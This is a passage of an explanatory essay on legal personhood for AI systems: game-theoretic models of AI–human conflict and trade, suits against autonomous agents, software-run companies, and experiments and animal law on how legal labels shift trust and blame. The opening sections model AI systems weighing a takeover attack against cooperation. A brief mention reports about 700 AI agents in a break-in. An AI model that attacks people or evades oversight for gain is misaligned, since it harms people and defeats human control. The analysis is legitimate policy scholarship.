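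A right not to be deleted might seem to help. Humans could still make the AI systems work for them but would have to treat them somewhat better. Suppose this changes the payoffs in the lower-left cell from 0 and 5,000 to 1,500 and 3,500. The AI systems now do better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by using them than by leaving them alone.

Salib and Goldstein think this peace would be fragile. Everything the right gives the AI systems comes from humans, who would be tempted to withdraw it. There may also not be enough to satisfy both sides. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI systems would still need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to ignoring the AI systems, for a total of more than 4,000.

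Trade is different because it creates value. If an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time, each side receives something it values more than what it gave. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. If one side breaks the contract, a court makes it pay, and each side gets only 2. A successful attack still brings 5,000, but it ends the trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, so peace is more profitable than a successful attack.

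### Whether the peace would hold

War is still possible in the game even with contracts. If humans are going to attack, an AI system does better by attacking too, since its payoff is 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace and war are therefore both stable, and peace depends on each side believing that the other will choose it. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because giving up profitable control over them would show that humans meant to cooperate.

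The result also depends on patience. The count of 1,667 exchanges treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if the players valued later gains less, they would generally just need more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series is worth only

3 / (1 − d)

The whole series of exchanges is worth more than 5,000 only if d is greater than 0.9994. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, d is 0.999 and the series is worth 3,000, so attacking is worth more however long the trading might last. A small chance that trade will break down at each step has the same effect as impatience. With daily exchanges, the AI system could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace, but with weekly exchanges, the limit is about 3%.

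The model also fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, but if humans became rich by trading with AI systems, they would own more worth taking. This would matter if the new wealth was data centres and power stations, but not if most of it was knowledge or health, which an attacker could not easily seize.

Peace also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system could hire people even if it were better than them at everything. If a shortage of computer chips limited its progress, it might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing time for more valuable work. But if its progress were limited by electricity, which people also need to live, it might gain more by taking their share than by hiring them.

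Wealth could make an AI system dangerous as well as cooperative. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. They would bar an AI system from buying weapons or political influence and from improving its own abilities without human oversight, and they might require it to report how it used its computing power. They would not give it a right to copy itself or a general right to privacy. A system that broke the rules could lose money or its permission to trade. The penalties would have to be harsh because a system might move towards uncontrollable power before harming anyone.

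A company spends heavily on training a model because it expects to own what the model produces. If the model could keep its earnings, the company would have less reason to build it. The law could offset this by giving the company a share, but a large share would leave the model with less to lose.

For ordinary harms, the argument for contract and property rights is currently weak. A fine on the pharmacy's chatbot would change its conduct only if the chatbot wanted money for its own purposes and adjusted its behaviour to avoid losing it. Otherwise, the developer would have to retrain it.

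### Suing software as if it were a ship

A legislature could also make an AI system answerable for harm without giving it the full set of rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* recommends separate bundles of rights and duties, which would allow this. Its main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then harms someone, there may be nobody left to sue.

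Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself, because its owner may live abroad or hide behind several companies. The court arrests the ship and can sell it if nobody appears to defend it and pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or order someone to stop its software. The agent would first need a stable legal identity, for example through an official register or a cryptographic key.

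The analogy with ships works well for money but poorly for software. There is only one of each ship, and it can't leave port while under arrest, whereas a program may be running in several countries at once, and seizing one copy doesn't affect the rest. It can also be unclear what counts as one agent. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. If each had been a legal person, Hugging Face would have had 700 defendants, probably none with any money. If the underlying model had been the legal person, a penalty would have fallen on every copy, including those that took no part in the break-in.

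A claimant who sues a ship can generally sue its owner as well. A legislature could write the same rule for AI agents, which would remove most of the liability shield. But American maritime law can also protect owners separately. After the container ship *Dali* destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, its owner and manager asked a court to limit their liability to about $44 million, far less than the losses. They based that figure on the value of the ship and its cargo fees after the accident.

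Legal personhood makes most sense for software that has assets but no identifiable owner. Such cases may become more common as AI agents become able to earn money. If there is an owner, giving the agent a separate legal identity adds little unless the owner remains liable too.

### Companies run by software

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software can already get most of the powers of a legal person by running a company. In articles published in 2014 and 2015, he described how someone could do this with a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of American business whose owners are called members:

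1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rules, which requires it to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She leaves the LLC, which now has no members.

The LLC is still a legal person, and the program controls it. The program itself is not a legal person, so a statute that denies personhood to AI would not obviously prevent the arrangement.

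The third step is the main difficulty, because under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC must dissolve after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this requirement, because the statute does not list it among the rules that members cannot change. He also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that each always had a member.

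Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that Bayern misreads the statutes. Legislators wrote them for businesses that people own, and Scherer thought courts would not let a technical reading produce a company with no people in it. No court has settled the dispute. Even if Bayern is right about some American states, the method would not work everywhere, since a British company must have at least one human director.

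Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control companies, but thought this would be dangerous because criminals could use such companies to hold money and carry out plans that no individual could be punished for. LoPucki doubted that states would prevent this, because they compete for the fees that companies pay to register.

People need a company without members less than this debate suggests, because someone can remain the only member of an LLC and follow the program's decisions. If the program harms a customer, the customer can sue the LLC, and can also sue the member for the member's own carelessness, such as knowingly choosing an unsafe program. Otherwise the member's savings are generally safe. A small developer can therefore get much of the protection that critics fear AI personhood would give by forming an ordinary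 company and keeping little money in it.

Wyoming partly recognises companies run by software. Since 2021 it has let people register blockchain organisations as LLCs managed by an algorithm, although these still have members. Members of organisations that don't register take a greater risk. After hackers stole cryptocurrency through the trading system bZx, its users sued, and in 2023 a federal judge in California let them argue that people who held voting tokens in the organisation behind it were partners. Partners can be personally liable for all of a business's debts, so investors who thought they were backing autonomous software could have had to pay for its failures.

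## How labels change the way people treat AI

A law that made chatbots legal persons, or declared them to be products, would also signal to the public something about what they are. Users might then trust them differently, blame them differently when something goes wrong, or treat them better or worse. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to be told that the law classifies the same AI system as a product, a tool or a legal person, and comparing the groups' responses. No published experiment appears to have done this.

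Researchers have varied other descriptions instead, such as an AI system's name, its supposed motives or how independently it acts. They have mainly measured trust, blame and moral concern. A description can change one of these without changing the others. A user may trust a chatbot's advice completely and still see nothing wrong with insulting it.

### Trust and reliance

Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave the same decision-making system ten different names, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected how fair people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. It did not affect how capable they thought the system was, or their ratings of procedural justice, which concerns how a decision is reached. People who trust a system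 more because of its name therefore have no better reason to rely on it.

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told each participant that a chatbot was either caring, manipulative or without motives. The chatbot offered mental health support (Zewe, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*). Everyone then talked to the same system, but those who thought it cared about them found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

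Pataranutaporn and colleagues report this result for people who perceived a caring motive, and these were not necessarily the people who heard about one. People have to believe a description before it can have this effect, and the same would be true of a legal label.

Most legal labels don't describe motives. The duty of loyalty in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to doing so. Users might take that duty as a sign that the software cares about them and trust the software more, even if the company behind it had only accepted a legal duty.

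Both experiments mainly show what people say about trust. Reliance would appear in their behavior, such as whether the pharmacy's customer takes the two medicines without asking a pharmacist.

### Blame

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used two of the four legal labels, "tool" and "agent", though not in their legal senses. Some participants read about an AI tool that a human artist had used to make a picture. Others read about an AI artist that acted as an agent, and they gave the AI more responsibility for the picture. The second description also gave the AI humanlike traits, so the result does not show the effect of the word "agent" alone.

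Findings about credit may not apply to blame. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a good text when the language model had been trained on the users' own earlier work. Such training made no significant difference to how much participants blamed users for harmful texts, with a partial exception in China.

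People also hold AI responsible while regarding it as a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants judged stories about AI assistants that either spoke or gave signals such as a vibrating wheel. They held the assistants partly responsible but, when asked afterwards, mostly described them as tools. Jurors who accept that an AI system is legally a tool may therefore still feel that it was partly at fault.

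Many people want to punish AI. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,315 Americans a story from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human did something wrong. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. A demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

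The same participants doubted that punishing a machine would work. On a scale from −2 to +2, they disagreed that it would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine could not pay a fine. They did think machines could learn from their wrongdoing (+0.55), and Lima and colleagues suggest that this could explain the wish to punish. Their data count against this explanation, because participants who believed machines could learn in this way were no keener on punishment than anyone else.

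The belief that punishment deters was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.34. Lima and colleagues infer that people might want to punish AI less if they learned that it could not be punished like other legal persons, or more if the law gave it property. They did not test either idea. The correlation could also arise because people angry with a machine persuade themselves that punishing it would do some good.

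The researchers varied whether they described the machine as "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Participants held autonomous agents more responsible, but the description accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their answers, compared with about 35% for whether the wrongdoer was a human, a robot or an AI program. Calling the machine autonomous also reduced the blame on its supervisor and increased the blame on other parties, such as its manufacturer. A legal label that made AI seem more independent might therefore shift blame from users to developers without changing the total much.

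### When jurors learn that AI is not a legal person

Participants in that study rated each party separately, so they could blame the machine without blaming anyone else less. But jurors in American injury cases often have to divide fault into percentages that add up to 100, and they have to assign any share they would like to give an AI system to somebody else.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where that share goes. In its experiment, which comes closest to testing legal status, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in two of four cases, such as one in which an AI system deletes business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault for the deleted data and saw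 no reason to blame the company separately, because the company had not been directly involved.

The researchers then told everyone that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had first divided the fault for a leaked manuscript identically now divided it differently. The last column adds an invented loss of $100,000 and assumes the law reduces the victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault.

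| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Damages due to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, before the notice | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Participant A, after it | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Participant B, after it | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Participant C, after it | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Participant A moved all of the AI's fault to the company, Participant B scaled up everyone's share in proportion, and Participant C put more of the fault on the victim and the user. In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI (73%), the victim, the user or both ended up with noticeably more fault than if the company had absorbed the AI's share. But many of these participants did roughly what Participant B did, which is a natural response when one of four options is removed. The victim or user gained more than a proportional share in 26 of 95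 cases (27%).

Even the lower figure is hard to attribute to the legal message. The notice gave participants legal information and also removed the AI from the form, and either could have changed their answers. Every participant received the notice, so nobody knows how many would have revised their figures if the researchers had asked again without it. The researchers also didn't tell any group that the AI *was* a legal person.

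The notice also said only what the AI was not. With a different legal label, jurors could have known who was responsible for the AI's fault. If the law treated the AI like the company's employee, a court would add the AI's share of the fault to the company's. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court combined the two shares into 64%, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect all the damages from one defendant.

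Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow rule of joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, the company in Participant C's version of the case would owe up to $75,000 instead of $30,000, which would help the victim if the user, the other defendant, had no money. The rule would not restore the $15,000 the victim lost when Participant C raised the victim's share of the fault from 10% to 25%.

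Jurors did not seem to blame the AI because they thought it had a mind. The amount of fault they assigned to it was at most weakly related to how much they thought the AI systems they used could plan and control themselves (a correlation of 0.12) or feel pain and pleasure (0.11). Two-thirds of jurors gave those systems the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure. A law declaring that AI cannot feel would therefore do little to stop people from blaming it.

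### Moral concern

Names and stories can make people more reluctant to damage a machine. YES! Magazine's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015) describes an informal exercise in which the MIT researcher Kate Darling had people name robots and play with them, then asked them to torture and kill the robots. Most people hesitated. *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) followed this with a controlled experiment in which people had to strike a Hexbug, a toy robot the size of a large insect.

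Participants in an experiment hesitated longer before striking a robot if they had first heard a story about it. In Science Friday's *How Strong Is The Human-Robot Bond?*, Darling recalls that some were told the robot was called Frank, that he liked to play and that his favourite colour was red. Darling and colleagues also found that participants' scores for empathic concern were more closely related to their hesitation when the robot had a story.

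This is one of the few studies in the field to measure what people do to a machine. A statute could affect whether developers give chatbots personal details such as a favourite colour. If product liability led developers to drop names and life stories from companion chatbots, users might treat them less gently without ever having heard of the law. The legal label would then have changed users' moral concern through its effect on chatbot design.

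Legal examples can also change what people think AI is owed. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 American internet users about 11 possible rights for future AI systems and robots. On average, participants opposed every right except protection from cruel treatment. They then read one of four sets of cards for about a minute and a half and answered questions about the same rights again.

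| What the cards described | Participants | Change in support (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-human entities that already have rights, such as a river in New Zealand | 306 | 0.44 |
| The general point that legal persons need not be human | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars' disagreement about the criteria for personhood | 286 | 0.14 |
| Groups of humans who had or still have limited rights, such as slaves, women and children | 382 | 0.13 |

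If the answers followed a bell curve, a change of 0.44 standard deviations would leave the average participant more supportive than about 67% of participants had been beforehand. But the average answer did not move from opposition to support for any of the rights. After reading about rivers and other non-human entities, participants changed their answers most on the rights to sue and be sued, make contracts and own assets. Companies already have these rights, so participants may have learned that personhood can be a practical arrangement, without necessarily becoming more concerned about AI for its own sake.

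Everyone in the experiment read cards that leaned somewhat towards AI rights, and some people may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The comparison between cards is more reliable because the researchers assigned the cards at random. Examples of non-human rights-holders increased support by 0.31 standard deviations more than examples of humans with limited rights.

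Lima and colleagues also varied how they worded each right. For some rights, people were more supportive of a limit on human conduct, such as "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs", than of a statement about what AI systems should have. A legislature that wanted to protect AI might therefore meet less resistance if it restricted what people may do without changing the systems' legal status.

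### What the public would accept

Surveys show how a new legal status for AI would compare with public opinion. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults about nine groups, including companies, animals, future generations and AI systems that could feel pleasure and pain. 33% thought sentient AI included at least some "persons", compared with 48% for animals and 54% for companies, and 35% thought sentient AI should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. Both figures for sentient AI were the lowest for any group.

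Despite opposition to personhood, participants thought the law should protect the welfare of sentient AI at a level of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, about twice the 24 they thought it currently provided. They wanted slightly less protection for companies, at 48, although most accepted that companies could be persons.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports more recent figures from the third wave of the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, which began in 2021. In November and December 2024, 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 Americans believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% did not and 38% were unsure. Two-thirds supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Opinion may well have changed since then, because people now have two more years' experience of much better chatbots.

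The researchers put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that many academics use to recruit participants. This group showed less moral concern for AI, and only 57% supported the ban. Martínez and Winter recruited through Prolific, so their survey may understate support for protecting AI. Nguyen and colleagues also used it, but the effect on their results is harder to guess because they studied blame.

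A statute denying AI personhood would match what most Americans already seem to think, so they would learn little from it. A statute granting it would be more informative, but also more likely to cause a backlash.

### A description on a screen and a status in law

Participants in these experiments usually answered within minutes of reading a description and heard no arguments against it. Few chatbot users would hear about a real statute, and those who did would probably hear from its opponents too. In these respects, the experiments likely exaggerate the effect a legal label could have.

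In another respect, these experiments may understate the effect of a legal label. A law is public, so people can infer from it what others think, as Britons did during the lockdown. Someone who reads alone that a robot is called Frank doesn't learn what their neighbours would think of smashing it.

Many of the descriptions also gave people reasons to expect the AI to behave differently. People would expect a caring chatbot to give kinder answers than a manipulative one, but making a chatbot a legal person would not itself change how it works. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021) surveyed 200 people and found that attitudes to robot rights depended partly on the thoughts and feelings people expected robots to ever have. If that relationship is causal, a legal status would increase moral concern mainly among people who took it as evidence that AI could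 have such thoughts and feelings.

A legislature that made AI systems "persons" just to simplify lawsuits could lead some users to believe that the systems had feelings. Martínez and Winter compare their survey of the public with a separate survey of more than 500 American law professors, of whom only about 6% thought that any artificially intelligent beings counted as persons under the law. They suspect that lawyers and other people understand "person" differently. The gap may also partly reflect a difference in the questions, since only the public was asked specifically about AI that can feel.

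A law could require chatbots to display their legal label. A user who saw "this is a product" at the start of every conversation would be in much the same position as Langer's participants, and researchers could test the notice before the law took effect. But few of the people concerned may notice a change that appears only in the text of a law, as when American cities replaced pet "owner" with "guardian".

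### What regular use might do

A user may encounter a legal label once but talk to a chatbot every day. Suppose a new law raises her odds that the chatbot is a mere object from even to 3 to 1, and each friendly conversation then lowers those odds by 5%. After 22 conversations, the odds are back to about even (3 × 0.95²² ≈ 0.97), which cancels the law's effect. A careful user would discount most of these conversations, because the developer trained the chatbot to be friendly and the twentieth friendly chat adds little evidence to the first. But people may not reason this way about something that comforts them.

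Early beliefs can also shape conversations. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found signs of a feedback loop in which the user and the chatbot reinforced the user's initial view of the chatbot. Someone who expects a caring companion may write more warmly and get warmer replies. A label would then matter most to new users, and its effect could grow with use. Their experiment was too short to show whether the effect grows or fades over months.

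The survey evidence is also unclear. In the 2024 wave of the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, 64% of the Prolific sample had had a conversation with an AI system or robot, compared with 29% of the nationally representative sample. The Prolific sample was less concerned about AI and less likely to think that sentient AI existed. These differences might mean that familiarity makes people see chatbots as ordinary software, but people who read or watched more about AI tended to be more concerned about it. The differences in demographics and experience that Pauketat and colleagues measured explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern between the samples.

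A study that followed new users for several months could separate these explanations, particularly if it randomly assigned some of them to a chatbot that displayed its legal status. It would also need to record how users behaved in private, since someone who says in a survey that AI deserves respect may still scream at a chatbot.

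## What changed when law reclassified animals and rivers

Lawmakers have been changing the legal status of animals for two centuries, and of rivers more recently. These changes have had years to affect courts, farms and homes, whereas experiments with labels on a screen last a few minutes.

The law changed in three ways. Cruelty laws restricted what people could do to animals but still treated them as property. Later laws declared that animals are sentient or that they are not things. In a few cases, courts or legislatures considered making an animal or a river a legal person.

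### Cruelty laws that left animals as property

In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle, sheep and similar animals "wantonly and cruelly". An owner could now commit a crime against his own horse, although it was still his property and he could sell it or have it slaughtered.

London had no professional police force at the time, so the law depended on private citizens willing to bring offenders before a magistrate. Richard Martin, the member of Parliament who sponsored the Act, prosecuted some of the first cases himself. In 1824 he helped found the society that became the RSPCA, which paid inspectors to look for offenders in the streets and at the Smithfield livestock market.

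New York had banned cruelty to horses, cattle and sheep by 1829, but hardly anyone enforced the ban. In 1866 Henry Bergh founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA). A state law of 1867 protected "any living creature" and gave the society unusual powers, allowing its agents to make arrests and the society to receive the fines. Bergh and his agents began stopping overloaded horse-drawn trams in the street.

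The society kept this role for well over a century. At the start of 2014, the city's police took over most of the work, and by the society's count, arrests for cruelty more than doubled within a year. Neither the offence nor the legal status of animals had changed. The increase shows how much a law of this kind depends on who enforces it, though it doesn't prove that there was less cruelty.

### Animals as victims in Oregon

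Oregon's courts still treat animals as property but have gone further than most in recognising them as victims of crime. A jury convicted a farmer, Arnold Nix, of neglecting 20 starving horses and goats. The trial judge merged the 20 guilty verdicts into one conviction because he thought only people could be victims of a crime. In 2014 the Oregon Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the neglect law exists to protect individual animals from suffering, so each animal was a victim and its neglect was a separate offence. The court later withdrew this decision because the state had not been entitled to appeal, but a lower appeals court reached the same result in another case in 2015.

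Animals' legal status also affected a ruling on searches. In *State v. Newcomb* (2016), a vet took blood from a starving dog without a warrant, after an officer had lawfully seized the dog. The test showed no disease that could explain the dog's condition, which pointed to neglect. The owner argued that the test was an illegal search of her property, like opening a locked suitcase. The Oregon Supreme Court held that a dog differs from a suitcase because its owner has a legal duty to care for it. The court also mentioned that the legislature had described animals as sentient in 2013.

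The declaration of sentience therefore helped a prosecutor keep a piece of evidence. It could help because Oregon already had a neglect offence and officials who investigated it. In Nix's case, the court relied mainly on the wording and purpose of the neglect law, so it might well have ruled the same way without the declaration.

### "Animals are not things"

Austria's civil code has distinguished animals from things since 1988, and Germany's since 1990. Section 90a of the German code begins "Animals are not things" and adds that special statutes protect them. But it still applies the rules on things to animals, with any necessary modifications, unless another law provides otherwise, so people in Germany can still buy, sell and inherit dogs.

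In *Neither persons nor things*, Bernet Kempers (2021) compares how courts treated animals in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Belgium, all of which have adopted a clause of this kind. Germany changed several specific rules at the same time, while the Netherlands changed only the definition. Comparing these two countries can therefore help separate the effect of the declaration from that of the rules that came with it.

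In Germany, someone who damages a thing normally doesn't have to pay for repairs that cost far more than the thing is worth. For cars, the limit is about 130% of the market value. Among other changes, the 1990 law exempted the treatment of injured animals from this principle. In 2013 a Munich court accepted a bill of €2,200 for treating an eight-year-old dog that had cost €175, when the rule for cars would have set a limit of less than €230.

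But in 2005, before the Dutch code separated animals from things, a Dutch court awarded more than €1,000 for treating a cat worth less than €50, on the grounds that pets are part of the family. The German rule made such awards more predictable, but Dutch judges could make them without a special rule or a new legal status for animals.

Another change protected pets from their owners' creditors. Germany exempted animals kept at home for non-commercial purposes from seizure, unless they were very valuable and sparing them would cause the creditor serious hardship. A Berlin court applied that exception in 2007 to a debtor's koi carp and parrots. The specific rule mattered more than a general declaration that animals are not things. The Dutch civil code contained such a declaration by 2018, but bailiffs still took a debtor's dog that year.

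The declaration's effects were least predictable in divorce cases. In 1996 a German judge cited section 90a and thought that a spouse who had lost the dog in the divorce could be allowed to spend time with it. Another German court refused a similar request in 2003 because the law on visits covers only children. In 2000, two decades before Belgium adopted its clause, a Brussels court gave a woman the right to walk her former partner's dog for an hour a week. Bernet Kempers points out that many rulings that took account of animals' interests or people's attachment to them came before the clauses did. She thinks the clauses made an existing trend explicit, which would mean that the trend led to the clauses.

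Differences between countries also often came from rules that had little to do with animals. French and Belgian courts may compensate an owner for grief when someone kills a pet, and France's highest court allowed this for a horse in 1962. German and Dutch courts refuse because their law rarely compensates emotional loss of any kind. A German court explained in 2011 that section 90a does not make animals equal to humans. Oddly, a person whose dog attacks a neighbour's cat may owe less if the cat dies than if it survives and needs expensive treatment.

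The declarations sometimes helped animals. *animal rights law session 8*, a set of teaching slides from the Max Planck Institute, notes that courts in some countries have relied on animals not being things when interpreting other rules in animals' favour. But less sympathetic judges can cite the same declarations. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice used section 90a to hold that the ordinary rules on seizing goods still applied to animals.

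### Declarations in the European treaty and in Quebec

Since 2009, Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has recognised animals as sentient beings. It requires the EU and its member states to pay "full regard" to their welfare in areas such as farming, transport and research, while respecting national customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

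The European Court of Justice drew on Article 13 in 2020 when it upheld a Flemish law that required slaughterhouses to stun animals, including in religious slaughter. But in *Felicísima v Iberia* (2025), a passenger whose dog escaped on the way to the plane could not use the article to get more compensation. The court treated the dog as luggage, so the ordinary limit on an airline's liability for lost luggage applied. Article 13 helped a government defend a duty that its legislature had already created, but it did not give the passenger a new claim against the airline.

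Quebec amended its civil code in 2015 to state that animals are not things but sentient beings with biological needs, though property rules still apply to them, as in Germany. The same legislation created a new animal welfare law, with fines of up to 250,000 Canadian dollars and possible prison sentences for repeat offenders. The penalties could explain any improvement in how people in Quebec have treated animals since then as easily as the declaration could. The new status did not give animals a right to life. In 2019 the province's Court of Appeal let Montreal put down a dog that had attacked several people, although a rescue group wanted to send it to a sanctuary.

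### Crabs in Britain

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 comes closer to being purely a declaration. It recognises all vertebrates other than humans as sentient, along with cephalopods such as octopuses and decapods such as crabs and lobsters, but it does not forbid anyone to hurt them. Ministers added the invertebrates after the London School of Economics reviewed the scientific evidence.

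Instead, the Act created the Animal Sentience Committee, which examines whether ministers have properly considered the effects of their policies on animals. Ministers must answer its reports in Parliament within three months, but they may reject its advice. In 2025 the committee asked for a central body to coordinate the enforcement of animal welfare law, and for a minimum level of funding and staff. The UK government rejected both requests in *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2025), saying that a new body would be costly and slow to set up. It agreed on other points, such as publishing better data about enforcement on farms.

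The recognition of crabs and octopuses did not change older laws. In an opinion for the committee, Meredith and Hawkins (2026) found that the main law against cruelty, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, still excludes both. Ministers could extend it to invertebrates without a new Act of Parliament. The law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not crabs, so a scientist can still perform a painful procedure on a crab without a licence or an ethical review.

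The government has slowly started to address this gap. *Regulation of decapods* (Reynolds, 2026), a Home Office letter, sets out a plan that begins with training, voluntary reporting and voluntary welfare standards written by the industry. Ministers will consider legal protection only later. The letter appeared four years after Parliament recognised crabs as sentient.

Cooks have come under more pressure than scientists. Regulations on killing animals already made it an offence to cause invertebrates "avoidable" pain or distress. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), the Animal Law Foundation and other groups argue that boiling a lobster alive already breaks this rule. Parliament has recognised that lobsters can suffer, and the groups say this suffering is avoidable because boiling can take several minutes to kill a lobster, while a competent person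 can split its body in no more than ten seconds.

Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports that the foundation put this argument to the government and threatened to sue. In December 2025, the government's animal welfare strategy for England promised guidance making clear that live boiling is "not an acceptable killing method". The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* notes that the strategy contained no new ban or timetable. The shellfish industry's trade association, SAGB, promised in its *crustacean welfare statement* (2026) to revise its advice once the guidance came out. In July 2026, the foundation and its allies were still citing the guidance as a commitment when they asked the Welsh government to do the same.

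The declaration of sentience mattered in kitchens because an existing rule forbade avoidable suffering, and people could previously have said that a lobster doesn't suffer. The law on experiments protects only the animals on a list, and recognising crabs as sentient did not add them to it. A new legal status seems to have more effect on an open-ended duty than on a closed list.

Even the open-ended duty was hard to find. Meredith and Hawkins write that the killing regulations leave out crabs and octopuses, but their own comparison of the laws lists invertebrates as covered by the rule on avoidable suffering. If the government's advisers can be unclear about this, few chefs are likely to have known they had a duty.

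The scientific review might have been enough without the Act, since campaigners could have taken the evidence directly to a court. The Act gave them official confirmation and made it awkward for ministers to disagree. There is no good evidence yet on how many restaurants have changed their methods.

### Shoppers and hens

No published study appears to have measured attitudes to animals before and after a sentience law. Restaurant Online mentions a YouGov poll in which almost 80% of Britons said it was unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if they feel pain. The poll came after the Act, and this response was conditional on the animals feeling pain, so it cannot show whether the Act persuaded anyone that they do.

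A California study comes closer to measuring a change. *The Effect of Proposition 2 on the Demand for Eggs in California* (Lusk, 2011) used supermarket sales data to test whether shoppers changed what they bought during the campaign for Proposition 2, a law requiring farmers to give egg-laying hens enough room to turn around and stretch their wings. About 63% of the state's voters supported the law in November 2008, but it would not take effect until 2015.

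Lusk compared San Francisco and Oakland with Dallas, where the main newspaper did not cover the proposition. Demand for cage-free eggs rose by 180% and demand for organic eggs by 20% in the Californian cities, while demand for both hardly changed in Dallas. Shoppers faced no penalty for buying ordinary eggs, so incentives cannot explain the difference.

The 180% increase was from a low starting point, because few people had been buying cage-free eggs. Animal Charity Evaluators reports that cage-free eggs' share of spending on eggs rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Each additional article about the proposition in the *San Francisco Chronicle* was associated with a fall in weekly demand of about 4,700 conventional eggs, in a market of roughly 5 million. Even 28 articles, the most in the data, would imply a fall of less than 3%.

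The change also came before the vote, so Lusk measured the effect of a campaign and not of a law. Many of the articles presumably described how farmers kept hens in cages, which could have changed what people bought even if voters had later rejected the proposition. People around San Francisco may also have been turning to cage-free eggs faster than people in Dallas for reasons unrelated to the campaign. Lusk told Animal Charity Evaluators that he had chosen Dallas only because the campaign was unlikely to reach it.

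Farmers changed much more than shoppers did. Purdue University's *California animal welfare laws led to higher egg prices, lower production* (2017) describes a later study in which Lusk and Conner Mullally analysed 16 years of data. Producers began taking hens out of crowded cages before the 2015 deadline. California produced more than 5 billion eggs every year from 2008 to 2013 but fewer than 3.5 billion in both 2015 and 2016, according to IFT's *animal welfare laws may lead to higher egg prices lower production*. By autumn 2016, egg prices were about 9% higher than they would have been without the laws.

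Farmers who broke the law risked a fine or jail, and a companion law applied the same standard to eggs from other states. The law therefore changed conditions for hens even when the shoppers buying their eggs had never thought about the hens. IFT notes that more and more people say in surveys that they want cage-free eggs, but their purchases have not kept pace. A law that relied only on its message would have had to persuade shoppers to buy the eggs they say they want.

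### Owners and guardians

Around 2000, the campaign group In Defense of Animals began persuading American cities to replace "owner" with "guardian" in their pet laws, starting with Boulder, Colorado. The new word generally brought no new duties, so these laws are an unusually clear example of a change in label alone.

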